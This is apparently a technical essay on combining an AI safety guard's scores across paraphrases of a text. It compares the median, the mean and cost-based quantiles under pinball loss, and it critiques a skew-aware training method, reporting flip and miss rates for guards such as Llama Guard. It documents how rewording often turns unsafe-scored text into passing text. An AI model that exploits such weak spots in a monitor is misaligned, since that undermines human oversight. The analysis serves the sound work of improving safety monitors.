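The guarantee itself also does not apply to paraphrases. It requires numeric inputs, Gaussian noise and an attacker whose changes are small in measured distance. Those conditions make it possible to calculate how much the noisy copies of the original image overlap with those of the attacked image. Two wordings of a request may also lead to some of the same paraphrases, but no formula gives the overlap.

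The counting step would still work if we knew the most that a change of wording could shift the share of paraphrases above any threshold. If that limit were 10 percentage points, the new median would lie between the old 40th and 60th percentiles. An operator could estimate the limit by testing many rewordings, but an attacker might find one that causes a larger shift.

Smoothing also reduced accuracy in the original setting. With 2,000 noisy copies per image, the detector's average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, fell from 49% to 32%. In *Stochastic BIQA*, Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024) applied median smoothing to models that give an image a single quality score, which is closer to what a guard does. They note that plain median smoothing makes the scores agree less well with human ratings, and they trained a separate network to remove the noise before scoring.

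### Two judges against one

Researchers already use the median to combine scores from panels of language models. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models interview legal clients and analyze their cases. It used three models from different companies as judges and excluded a judge when the model under test came from the same company. It took the median of the three scores, or the mean when only two judges remained.

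Across 168,383 three-judge observations, using the mean instead of the median would have changed scores by an average of 0.035 to 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. The difference was largest for the two measures that required the most professional judgment, where about half of the scores would have moved by more than 0.05.

The argument for the median uses an example in which three judges score a memo 1, 1 and 0, where 1 means that the memo meets a requirement and 0 means that it doesn't. The median is 1, the majority's verdict, while the mean is 0.67, which matches no judge's verdict. This argument is reasonable when the question has a yes-or-no answer and both errors are equally bad. But the example shows only that the two rules differ, not which is closer to the truth.

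For a guard, an in-between value can be useful. If three paraphrases score 0, 0 and 1, the median is 0 and the text passes at any threshold above 0. The mean is 0.33, which matches none of the scores but reflects the single alarm, and an operator with r = 4 would flag the text.

A majority is also weaker evidence when the voters make the same mistakes. If nine independent judges were each right 70% of the time, a majority of them would be right 90% of the time. But in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of language models scored 72.0% on a test of logical inference, while its best member alone scored 71.8%. On a second test, the best member beat the panel. Nine paraphrases scored by one guard are likely to share even more errors.

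### When the minority is right

With a threshold of 0.5, a majority vote treats misses and false alarms alike, since five votes out of nine are enough either to flag a text or to pass it. An operator who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm has no reason to treat them alike. A text with four "unsafe" votes still passes, however high the scores behind those votes.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows that a majority vote can miss most invalid items when the judges share a bias toward accepting them. In the study, 14 language models checked feedback that other models had written for students on 366 faulty Python programs. Most judges recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid items. When four "invalid" votes were enough to reject an item, the panel caught 30.9%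 of the invalid items and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. If the 14 judgments were scores ordered from most to least valid, this rule would mean using the eleventh score instead of the median.

The four-vote rule helped, but it still missed 69% of the invalid items. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four was the best number. The judges were separate models, so the best number could be quite different for paraphrases scored by a single guard.

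Requiring fewer votes usually lowers accuracy on other cases. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) looks at panels of three judges that decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or conflicts. In almost half of the cases where a panel wrongly picked a side, one judge had reported the conflict and the other two had outvoted it. Letting any one judge veto a decision caught 89% of the conflicting cases, but it lowered accuracy on the claims that the evidence did support or refute from 78% to 67%.

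The robustness argument for the median holds only if the few high scores are errors. If they reflect a real harm, the median discards the guard's best evidence of it.

### Moving the threshold instead

A defender of the median can reply that the threshold should account for the costs. At r = 4, each score would count as an alarm from 0.2 upwards instead of 0.5. In the example, this adds 0.20 and 0.35, raising the number of alarms from two to four. A majority needs five, so the text still passes, as it must when the median is 0.15. The median leads to a flag only once r reaches about 5.7, whereas the mean leads to one from about 2.4.

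The reply works better for some lists of scores than for others. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.04 and four score 0.95. The median is 0.04 and the mean is 0.44. An operator who uses the median passes the text at any r below 24, even though the guard's scores mark four of the nine paraphrases as almost certainly unsafe. Overconfident guards make such lists more likely, and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 changes few of their votes.

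An operator with labelled examples could choose the median's threshold from data instead of using 1/(1 + r). That would help with the poor probabilities that put the median last among the 13 rules Charles Weng and colleagues compared. But a text with four scores of 0.05 in place of the four scores of 0.95 would also have a median of 0.04, so both texts would get the same verdict at every threshold. To separate them by vote, the operator has to flag on fewer alarms, which means choosing a higher quantile.

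## Choose the quantile from the cost ratio

The error costs can determine which quantile to use. Suppose the cost of a wrong estimate grows in proportion to the size of the error, and estimating too low costs r times as much per unit as estimating too high. The best estimate is then the quantile at level r/(1 + r). If r = 4, the level is 0.8, and the estimate for the nine example scores is the eighth-lowest, 0.70. An operator using this estimate would flag the text at any threshold up to 0.70.

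### Pinball loss

Suppose every text has a true degree of unsafeness, y, between 0 and 1. The operator can't observe y and has to settle on a single estimate, a. The loss is

r × (y − a) if the estimate is too low, and

a − y if it is too high.

Statisticians call this pinball loss and usually divide it by 1 + r, which makes the two rates q = r/(1 + r) and 1 − q. At r = 4, the rates are 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing by a constant doesn't change which estimate is best.

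To find the best estimate, consider raising a by a tiny amount. Let F(a) be the probability that the true value is no higher than a. With probability F(a) the estimate is already high enough, and raising it costs 1 per unit. With probability 1 − F(a) it is too low, and raising it saves r per unit. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

F(a) − r × (1 − F(a)),

and setting this to zero gives

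F(a) = r / (1 + r).

The best estimate is the r/(1 + r) quantile of y, the value that y falls at or below with that probability. It minimizes the expected cost because F(a) never decreases as a increases, so the derivative of the expected cost goes from negative to positive. *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) gives the same derivation and traces such solutions back at least to Edgeworth in 1888.

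When r = 1 the level is 0.5 and the best estimate is the median. At r = 9 the level is 0.9, and at r = 99 it is 0.99.

To apply this to paraphrases, the operator treats the nine scores as nine equally likely candidates for the true value. These are the total losses at r = 4:

| Estimate | Value | Loss from estimating too low | Loss from estimating too high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.15 | 6.28 | 0.25 | 6.53 |
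| Mean | 0.297 | 4.32 | 1.08 | 5.40 |
| 7th score | 0.35 | 3.68 | 1.40 | 5.08 |
| 8th score | 0.70 | 0.88 | 3.85 | 4.73 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0 | 5.61 | 5.61 |

The median does worst because it is far below the two highest scores. But the maximum does slightly worse than the mean, so a four-to-one cost ratio doesn't justify using the maximum.

The eighth score beats the seventh by only 0.35, although the two are far apart. Moving the estimate up from 0.35 towards 0.70 takes it further from seven scores and closer to two, so each unit of movement changes the total by 7 − 4 × 2 = −1. With a slightly lower r, the move would no longer pay:

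| Cost ratio r | Best estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.15 |
| 1.25 to 2 | 0.20 |
| 2 to 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 3.5 to 8 | 0.70 |
| Above 8 | 0.92 |

The best estimate doubles between r = 3 and r = 4, yet few operators could say with confidence which value applies to them. At r = 3.5, every number from 0.35 to 0.70 is equally good. Pernigo, Sen and Baroli (2024) explain in *Probabilistic energy forecasting through quantile regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that such ties arise whenever the level times the number of scores is a whole number, and that the convention is to take the smallest solution. Scoring more paraphrases usually makes the jumps smaller, although a high quantile is harder to estimate from a limited number of scores.

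### Skew moves the quantile but not the level

The derivation doesn't depend on the shape of F, so the best level is still r/(1 + r) when the scores are skewed in either direction or bunched at both ends.

Skew does change where that quantile lies. Subtracting each of the nine scores from 1 gives a list with a long tail on the low side:

0.08, 0.30, 0.65, 0.80, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95

At r = 4 the best estimate is again the eighth score, now 0.92. This is only 0.07 above the median, compared with 0.55 in the original list. An operator who wrongly uses the median therefore loses much more when the long tail is on the high side. The tail already affects the estimate through the value of the eighth score, so the operator doesn't need to change the quantile level as well.

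By the same reasoning, the level shouldn't depend on the model. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), which studies how to fine-tune language models without making them more harmful, reports each prompt's harm probability at the 90th percentile for Qwen models and at the 50th for Llama models. There may be good reasons for this in an experiment, but if the levels were based on costs, they would imply that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm for Qwen and equally bad for Llama.

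For guards that score safety instead of unsafeness, a quantile level of q becomes 1 − q. The 0.8 quantile of the unsafe scores corresponds to the 0.2 quantile of the safety scores, so an operator with r = 4 would report the second lowest of nine safety scores.

### Learning the quantile from a single text

So far the operator has needed all nine scores at run time, but quantile regression can predict the 0.8 quantile from the original text alone.

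Ordinary regression chooses coefficients that minimize squared errors, so it estimates the average outcome for cases with given features. Koenker and Bassett (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, showed that minimizing pinball loss, which gives an ordinary quantile, also works for a linear model. With outcomes yᵢ, features xᵢ and coefficients b, the method chooses b to minimize the total pinball loss between each yᵢ and its prediction xᵢ·b. The prediction then estimates a conditional quantile, the quantile among cases with the same features.

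Koenker gives a simple check on such a fit. If the model includes a constant term and the data contain no unusual coincidences, the share of outcomes strictly below their predictions is at most q and at least q minus the ratio of coefficients to cases. With 1,000 cases, 10 coefficients and q = 0.8, between 790 and 800 outcomes will lie below their predictions.

The relationship between features and outcome can be nonlinear. Pernigo and colleagues predicted Swiss electricity demand from the weather and the calendar, using 2021 data to fit their models and 2022 data to test them. At quantile level 0.8, linear quantile regression had a pinball loss of 0.085, while three more flexible methods had losses between 0.023 and 0.026. Neural networks can be trained with the same loss.

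An engineer could generate paraphrases of each training text and score them with the existing guard. They would then train a second model, or an extra output on the guard, to predict a number from the original text. The training loss would be the pinball loss between that number and each paraphrase's score, with q = 0.8 if r = 4. Each score above the prediction raises it with a weight of 0.8, and each score below lowers it with a weight of 0.2, so the adjustments cancel out when 80% of the scores lie below the prediction.

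This could work even with only a few paraphrases per text, because the model pools information from similar texts. But pooling causes errors when the model can't tell low-scoring texts from high-scoring ones. Suppose half of the texts have paraphrase scores near 0.1 and the other half have scores near 0.9. At level 0.8, the model will predict about 0.9 for all of them, and the operator will flag many low-scoring texts whose scores barely change with wording.

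When an operator wants several levels and each is learned separately, the model's 0.8 quantile can be lower than its median, which is impossible for real quantiles. In *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss*, List (2021) trained networks with a randomly chosen level for each example and gave them that level as an extra input. Earlier work had found that training on all levels together greatly reduces such crossings, and List rarely saw any after training. A guard trained this way could serve operators with different cost ratios.

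### Existing work on guards and reward models

No published guard appears to learn an upper quantile of its paraphrase scores with pinball loss. Pinneri and Louizos come closest, but they train the guard on precomputed targets by minimizing mean absolute error, which penalizes scores that are too high and too low equally. If the guard can't tell two groups of texts apart, its score will be near the median of their targets, so choosing targets cautiously makes the guard cautious about variation within a set of paraphrases but not about differences between sets.

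*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tests using paraphrases in training instead of at run time, by training a small stand-in model on them and then applying it to a single version of each input. This is competitive on some datasets, but the full method, which also combines paraphrases at run time, matches or slightly beats it on nearly every dataset. The result suggests that a single query may recover much of the benefit of paraphrasing, though the method produces a set of plausible answers, not a safety score.

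The best precedents for using pinball loss come from reward models, which score a language model's outputs so that training or search can favor the better ones. A process reward model scores an unfinished solution by how likely it is to end in a correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know*, a 2025 paper on calibrating such models, runs several continuations of each unfinished solution, records the share that succeed, and uses quantile regression to train the model to predict a low quantile of the success probability. The method uses a lower bound because the prediction determines how many attempts to make at a problem, and an average would allow too few attempts for many of the harder problems. A guard could use the same design, with paraphrase scores in place of success rates and a high quantile in place of a low one.

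*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) uses this kind of quantile regression as a baseline, with 11 levels instead of three. It points out that the designer has to fix the levels before training and that the model treats each one independently.

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, applied the method to reward models for general chat. He left the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model unchanged and fitted 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 attributes, including safety, with labels from the BeaverTails dataset. A small network then weighted the attributes according to the prompt and combined their quantiles into one distribution of rewards.

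On the benchmark RewardBench, Dorka's model scored 91.2 overall, against 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute. In the safety category it scored slightly lower, 91.1 against 92.2. These tests used the average of the predicted distribution, so they give little evidence of how useful its tails are.

In a second experiment, Dorka trained two chat models, one to maximize the average predicted reward and the other to maximize a measure that penalizes low rewards more heavily. The second model had higher reward quantiles at levels from 0.05 to 0.25 and a similar average. But the same reward model guided the training and scored the responses, so the experiment doesn't show that people would find fewer very bad responses.

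Predicting many quantiles does not by itself account for unequal error costs. The reward model in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) predicts a set of quantiles, but takes the median as the reward and uses the spread to give uncertain examples less weight. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses quantile regression, among other methods, to turn a judge model's raw outputs for each possible rating into an interval. An operator could use the upper end of such an interval as a cautious score, but would still have to choose its level based on the error costs.

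The quantiles in these papers also describe different things. Dorka's are meant to capture disagreement among people's values. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the quantiles of a safety cost over a language model's responses, because limiting only the average cost gives no guarantee about the worst responses. A guard's quantiles would instead measure how much its score depends on wording. The formula r/(1 + r) gives the level in all three cases.

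### A summary needs a stated loss

The eighth score is the best estimate under pinball loss at r = 4, and the mean is best under squared error. We can't say which is more accurate without first choosing a loss function. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) shows how misleading a comparison can be when the loss function isn't specified.

He simulated a volatile asset whose value each day is the square of a normally distributed number, so its distribution has a long right tail. Three forecasters predict the next day's value. The statistician knows exactly how the simulation works and forecasts the true mean. The optimist always says 5 and the pessimist always says 0.05. Gneiting scored 100,000 forecasts from each in four common ways. He then added a forecaster who knows as much as the statistician and also knows in advance which measure will apply:

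| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error as a share of the outcome | Error as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Informed forecaster | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Lower values are better. The pessimist, who knows nothing, beats the statistician on two measures, and the optimist beats her on another. She loses because these measures favor different forecasts, not because hers are flawed. The best forecast under absolute error is the median, which in this simulation is only 0.455 times the mean. When the error is measured as a share of the outcome, the best forecast is barely above zero. Businesses use that measure widely. In three of the four surveys Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it.

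He recommends announcing the loss in advance, or asking for a specific summary, such as the mean or the 0.8 quantile, and using a loss that suits it. The same advice applies to experiments with paraphrases. Charles Weng and colleagues ranked the mean far above the median by NLL. But NLL, like squared error, is a loss for which the mean is the best summary, so their ranking can't show that the mean is also best under pinball loss.

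Gneiting also sets out which losses suit a quantile, drawing on results by Thomson in 1979 and Saerens in 2000. Under mild smoothness conditions, a loss has the quantile at level q as its best answer for every distribution only if it has the form

q × (g(y) − g(a)) if the estimate is too low, and

(1 − q) × (g(a) − g(y)) if it is too high,

where g is a function that never decreases. Gneiting calls these losses generalized piecewise linear. Pinball loss is the case where g leaves its input unchanged. If g rises steeply around 0.5, errors that cross 0.5 become more expensive, but the ratio between the two rates stays the same, and so does the best estimate.

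### Probabilities and log-odds give the same quantile

For example, g can be the log-odds. This greatly changes the distances between the scores, but the eighth score is still the best estimate at r = 4. Its total loss on the log-odds scale is 25.6, compared with 27.1 for the seventh score and 32.0 for the maximum.

Koenker states the general rule that for any increasing function h, the quantile of h(Y) is h applied to the quantile of Y. This is why the median of the nine scores is the same on both scales while the mean is not.

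The rule also means that you can calibrate the scores before or after summarizing them, provided the calibration never reverses two scores. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive slope and isotonic regression all meet this condition. Calibrating the nine scores and taking the eighth gives the same result as taking the eighth and calibrating it, but with the mean the two results can differ. The rule requires the quantile to be one of the scores, because a value interpolated between two scores depends on the scale.

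The operator still has to set the threshold on the right scale, because if all of a guard's scores are too extreme, its eighth score will be too.

### Pinball loss as a collection of threshold decisions

Operators ultimately compare a number with a threshold, so a loss that grows smoothly with the size of the error may seem beside the point. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, proved that the two are closely connected. Every generalized piecewise linear loss is a weighted sum of simple decisions, one for each threshold t. At each threshold the penalty is

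q if the true value is above t but the estimate is not,

1 − q if the estimate is above t but the true value is not,

and zero if both are on the same side. The first error is a miss and the second a false alarm, and the ratio of their penalties is q/(1 − q), which equals r.

Pinball loss gives every threshold the same weight. Suppose the estimate is 0.15 and the true value is 0.70. The estimate leads to a miss at every threshold between the two, a range of 0.55. Each miss costs 4, so the total is 4 × 0.55 = 2.2, which is the pinball loss before dividing by 1 + r.

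The nine scores show why the quantile does well in this sum. Suppose again that each score is equally likely to be the true value. If the threshold is 0.5, two of the nine candidates lie above it and seven below. Passing the text costs 2 × 4 = 8 over the nine cases and flagging it costs 7, so flagging is slightly cheaper. The same calculation at three thresholds gives:

| Threshold | Cost of flagging | Cost of passing | Cheaper choice | Median (0.15) | Mean (0.297) | 8th score (0.70) | Maximum (0.92) |
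|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | 12 | Flag | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 0.50 | 7 | 8 | Flag | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| 0.80 | 8 | 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |

Only the eighth score leads to the lower-cost choice in all three rows, and it does so at every other threshold too. Using it is the same as flagging when at least two of the nine scores raise an alarm, and the cost ratio is the reason for requiring two.

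The result is useful when several teams use the same score. One might block text above 0.7 while another sends anything above 0.3 to a reviewer. If both have the same r, the quantile at level r/(1 + r) suits both, and whoever supplies the score doesn't need to know their thresholds. If only one threshold matters, many estimates do equally well. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, a score of 0.51 leads to the same action as a score of 0.70.

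Ehm and colleagues also explain the quantile as a rule for betting. Suppose a bettor can stake 1 that y will exceed t, and gets back 5 if it does. The bettor gains 4 if the bet wins and loses 1 otherwise, and should accept the bet exactly when the 0.8 quantile of y is above t.

Weather forecasters use an equivalent rule. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2018) considers someone who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L. This person can act either when the probability of the event is at least C/L or when the quantile at level 1 − C/L reaches the value that defines the event. With reliable forecasts, the two rules always agree. If protection against rain costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, the person should act when the 90% quantile of rainfall is above zero.

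The decomposition also gives a fairer way to compare two methods. Ehm and colleagues plot each method's average penalty against the threshold, which they call a Murphy diagram. If one method's curve is never higher than the other's, that method is at least as good under every loss that suits that quantile. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which thresholds matter. An operator could draw these curves for two guards, but would need reference values for how unsafe each text is.

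### When costs are not linear

Pinball loss is exactly the right loss when the operator chooses how much protection to use. In a second model, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suppose that each unit of protection costs C and each unit of harm beyond the protection costs L. Too much protection wastes C per excess unit, and too little costs an extra L − C per missing unit, so r = (L − C)/C. An operator who assigns review time in proportion to the estimated harm faces a similar problem. If a unit of review costs 1 and a unit of unreviewed harm costs 5, r is 4.

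The theorem by Ehm and colleagues allows nonlinear costs, since some thresholds can matter more than others. But the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm has to be the same at every threshold. If r is 4 at thresholds below 0.7 and 20 above, because missing a severe harm is especially bad, the best estimate for the example rises from 0.70 to 0.92, and no single cost ratio determines the quantile level.

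Other cost structures lead to other summaries. If the cost grows with the square of the error, and estimates that are too low are still four times as expensive, the best estimate is an expectile, which is related to the mean as a quantile is to the median. For the nine scores it is about 0.50. If pinball loss applies but errors of both kinds are weighted in proportion to how unsafe the text really is, Gneiting proves that the best estimate is the same quantile of the distribution after its possible values are weighted in the same way. At level 0.8 this gives 0.92. The estimates in the three cases are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.92, although all three have a four-to-one ratio in some sense.

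### What the paraphrase scores stand for

The calculation also treated each of the nine scores as equally likely to be the true value. But the scores are a guard's outputs, and their spread may be a poor measure of uncertainty about the true value.

Suppose the text has one true value, and each score equals that value plus independent noise that is zero on average. The nine scores have a standard deviation of 0.31, so their mean has a standard error of about 0.10. Under a rough normal approximation, the 0.8 quantile for the true value is about 0.38, while the 0.8 quantile of the scores is 0.70. As the operator added paraphrases, the quantile for the true value would approach the mean, but the quantile of the scores would not. Scores from one guard share many of their errors, so the real uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests, but there is no reason to expect it to match the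 spread of the scores.

A more basic difficulty is that the truth may not be a matter of degree. If a text is simply safe or unsafe, y is 0 or 1. With probability p that the text is unsafe, the expected loss from an estimate a is

r × p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × a.

The expected pinball loss is linear in a, so the best estimate is 1 if p is above 1/(1 + r) and 0 if it is below. This is the threshold rule for probabilities. If the mean of the paraphrase scores is the right probability, the rule uses only the mean, not the eighth score. An operator who reports the eighth score and also lowers the threshold to 0.2 may be counting the same costs twice.

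Dorka's safety attribute has the same problem because the BeaverTails labels are either safe or unsafe. The true quantile of such a label is 0 or 1 at each of the 19 levels. The case for reporting 0.70 is therefore strongest for a guard that grades the severity of harm, and much weaker for one whose score is the probability of a yes-or-no label.

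## Let the skew of the scores pick the quantile

Under pinball loss, the cost ratio determines the quantile level, regardless of the scores' skew. Pinneri and Louizos instead measure the skew of each set of paraphrase scores and use it to choose the level, without a cost ratio. They then use the chosen quantile as a training target for the guard.

### From paraphrase scores to a training target

The method needs no labels. A language model paraphrases each response, the guard scores every version, and the researchers filter the sets, partly by how much the scores within each set vary. They then convert the scores to log-odds, calculate Bowley's skewness, and use it to pick the target. The percentiles are of safety scores, so a right skew means a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest.

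| Safety scores in the set | Target percentile of the safety scores | Same level for unsafe scores |
|---|---|---|
| Right-skewed: a few look much safer than the rest | 25th | 0.75 |
| Left-skewed: a few look much less safe than the rest | 75th | 0.25 |
| Roughly symmetric | 40th | 0.60 |

When the scores are skewed, the target quantile is chosen to fall in the main cluster of scores, not the tail. If the tail stretches towards safe, the cluster is on the less safe side, so the target moves down; if it stretches towards unsafe, the target moves up. When there is no clear tail, the 40th percentile adds a little caution.

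Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't change which score sits at a given percentile, but it can change which row of the table applies. Suppose the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the safety scores are 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. Bowley's skewness is −0.56 for these scores, mostly because they are bunched near the maximum of 1. On the log-odds scale it is −0.07, which is close to symmetric. Dividing all the log-odds by a constant leaves Bowley's skewness unchanged. This helps a method aimed at overconfident guards, because an overconfident guard and its temperature-scaled version would sort the sets in the same way.

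The skewness measure can miss a tail that contains only a few scores. For example, nine paraphrases might have unsafe scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.90 and 0.95. The last two look almost certainly unsafe, but both lie above the upper quartile, so the skewness on the log-odds scale is only 0.08. The set counts as symmetric and gets a target of about 0.17. *Mean skewness measures* (2019) describes a more general version of Bowley's formula that replaces the quartiles with quantiles further out, which would pick up this tail.

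With the target p̂ in hand, the researchers train the guard to reduce the average absolute distance between it and the n scores pᵢ in the set:

loss = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

The training uses LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. These matrices are tiny (rank 1 for the larger guards and rank 2 for the smaller ones), and training takes four passes through the data on one GPU.

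This loss does not depend on whether a text is actually unsafe, so a guard that gave every text a score of 0.3 would have a loss of zero. The targets also change during training because the pipeline computes them from the guard's current scores. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) documents the danger in models that learn mathematics from their own majority answers. Training rewarded agreement even when the shared answer was wrong, and the models could collapse. Taking the majority answers beforehand from a fixed copy of the model kept training stable, with similar performance. The pipeline could easily take the same precaution by computing the paraphrase targets from a fixed copy of the guard before training.

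### Six guards before training

The experiment covers two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Qwen 1.5 4B wrote the responses and the paraphrases. The prompts came from *ToxiGen* (2022), a collection of more than 274,000 machine-generated statements about 13 identity groups, half toxic and half benign. The toxic ones mostly avoid slurs and profanity, which makes them hard to detect.

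The researchers measured consistency by the label flip rate, the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase receives the opposite label. They split this rate by the original's unsafe score. Across guards, it ranged from 36% to 75% for texts scored 0.75 or more, and from 24% to 83% for texts in the middle range. For texts scored 0.25 or below, it was under 1% for every guard.

Rewording often made an unsafe-looking text look safe, but hardly ever made a safe-looking text look unsafe. Some of this asymmetry is expected when unsafe-looking texts are rare, because an unusually high score tends to be followed by a lower one. The paraphrasing model may also have softened the wording. The filter meant to remove paraphrases that changed the meaning was weak, so some flips may be correct.

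A flip rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a trivial change would flip the label. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) measured this with a placebo that changed only the spacing. The study tested 19 guards that check the actions of AI agents, rewording the user's request while keeping the action the same. English rewordings changed the verdicts of general-purpose models at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the placebo did. For guards built for the job, the average excess was 1.3 to 3.5 points. These are rates per verdict, and the judged action never changed, so they aren't comparable with the flip rates above. A similar placebo there would have shown how many of the flips near 0.5 came from wording.

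### The mean and median as targets

The researchers trained each guard three times, once each with the mean, the median and the skew-aware quantile as the target, and measured accuracy on human-labelled responses from BeaverTails. Accuracy changes are percentages of the original accuracy, so a rise from 72.49% to 74.54% counts as a 2.83% increase. All figures are averages over three guards.

| Guards and target | Flips, clearly unsafe originals | Flips, middle range | Flips, clearly safe originals | Change in accuracy |
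|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, mean | – | 13.78% | 0.00% | −0.71% |
| Larger, median | – | 30.60% | 0.03% | −0.60% |
| Larger, skew-aware | 10.23% | 28.72% | 0.08% | +2.75% |
| Smaller, mean | – | 3.17% | – | −1.29% |
| Smaller, median | 6.66% | 12.00% | 0.05% | −1.46% |
| Smaller, skew-aware | 7.34% | 31.65% | 0.44% | +2.36% |

The mean has the lowest flip rate in several cells, but Pinneri and Louizos consider this consistency trivial. They say that training on the mean pushed scores towards safe, and that a guard that labels almost everything safe rarely changes its label between paraphrases. The dashes support this explanation, since they mark cases where some guard had no texts left in that range.

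The baseline flips suggest how averaging pushes scores toward safe. When a text looks unsafe and several of its paraphrases look safe, the average is a safer target than the original score. The reverse case is too rare to balance this. A guard trained on many such sets will learn to lower its unsafe scores, and there are no labels to correct it when it lowers them too far.

This doesn't explain the smaller guards' results, though. With the mean as target, they also have a dash at the safe end, but a guard that pushed everything towards safe would fill that range. Scores bunched in the middle would leave both ends empty, and would produce few flips if they all sat on the same side of 0.5. That would be a different kind of collapse, but it would also lower the loss.

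The accuracy losses are small. For the larger guards, using the mean lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. The paper reports the accuracy of the untrained Granite 8B as 80.77% in one place and 81.22% in another, a difference nearly as big. The skew-aware gains are larger, about 1.8 points for the larger guards and 1.4 for the smaller ones, so the evidence that the skew-aware target beats the other two is stronger than the evidence that the other two do harm.

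Pulling scores towards the mean doesn't have to hurt accuracy either. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies models that watch a robot and rate its progress towards a goal from 1 to 5. The paper trains one on human ratings, with an added penalty on the variance of its scores across rewordings of the goal, which pulls each score towards the mean. Under the most demanding rewordings, the share of robot recordings rated both a success and a failure fell from 20.0% to 5.7%, and the average error fell from 1.02 to 0.37 points. RoboReward-4B, which other researchers had trained for this task, already reached 8.6% and 0.46, so the human ratings probably accounted for much of the improvement. They would also have stopped the model from drifting, a protection the guards lacked.

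### Fewer misses, more false alarms

A bias towards flagging could raise accuracy on this benchmark, although Pinneri and Louizos take the accuracy gain as a sign that the skew-aware guards learned something about meaning instead. In *BeaverTails* (2023), 57% of the question-answer pairs in the smaller release are unsafe, and *SAFETY-J* (2024) counts 1,733 unsafe and 1,288 safe pairs in the test set. A guard that flagged every pair would be 57.4% accurate. ShieldGemma's accuracy was about 48% before training and 49% afterwards.

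The published figures make it possible to check for such a shift. Let e be the share of all texts that the guard gets wrong, and a the share that are safe and pass. With safe as the positive class, F1 = 2a/(2a + e), so

a = F1 × e / (2 × (1 − F1)).

For Llama Guard 8B before training, accuracy was 72.45% and F1 was 74.89%, which gives a = 41.1%. Safe texts make up 42.6% of the test set, so the guard flagged the other 1.5%. The rest of its errors must be misses. Safe has to be the positive class, because treating unsafe as positive would give Granite 2B a negative number of false alarms. The same calculation for all six guards gives:

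| Guard | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | False-alarm rate before | False-alarm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1B | 53% | 43% | 3% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 8B | 45% | 39% | 4% | 7% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 24% | 21% | 14% | 17% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 26% | 18% | 8% | 15% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 90% | 85% | 1% | 5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 90% | 88% | 1% | 2% |

After training, every guard missed less and raised more false alarms. Lowering the original guards' threshold has the same effect without training. The trained guards may still be better than the original ones with a lower threshold, but a comparison at a fixed threshold of 0.5 can't show it. To find out, someone would have to lower each original guard's threshold until its false-alarm rate matched the trained guard's, then compare the misses.

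Training improved some individual scores and worsened others. It raised Llama Guard 8B's unsafe score from 0.06 to 0.56 for a sentence claiming that women skip computer science because it is hard. Most people would call that an improvement. But it also raised the score for "Prevent any unauthorized access" from 0.10 to 0.56, and for "Don't let anyone in" from 0.79 to 0.88. These two sentences now receive the same label, but only because the guard now flags the first, which is harmless.

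Whether the shift lowers the total cost depends on the share of texts that are unsafe. On the BeaverTails test set, with r = 4, it lowers the total cost for Llama Guard 8B by about 12%. If only 2% of texts were unsafe, Hu's formula would give a total cost equivalent to about 720 false alarms per 10,000 texts before training and 1,010 after. Assuming the error rates carry over, the trained guard has the lower total cost only when more than about 12% of texts are unsafe.

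### What happened to the flips

The average label flip rate fell by nearly 60% after skew-aware training, from 36.1% to 14.9%. This is the paper's main result on consistency, and it depends heavily on the averaging method.

When the researchers split the texts at 0.5 instead of into three ranges, flips among texts first labelled unsafe fell for all six guards. Flips among texts first labelled safe rose for five:

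| Guard | Originals labelled unsafe, before | After | Originals labelled safe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1B | 79.5% | 36.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 8B | 59.1% | 50.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
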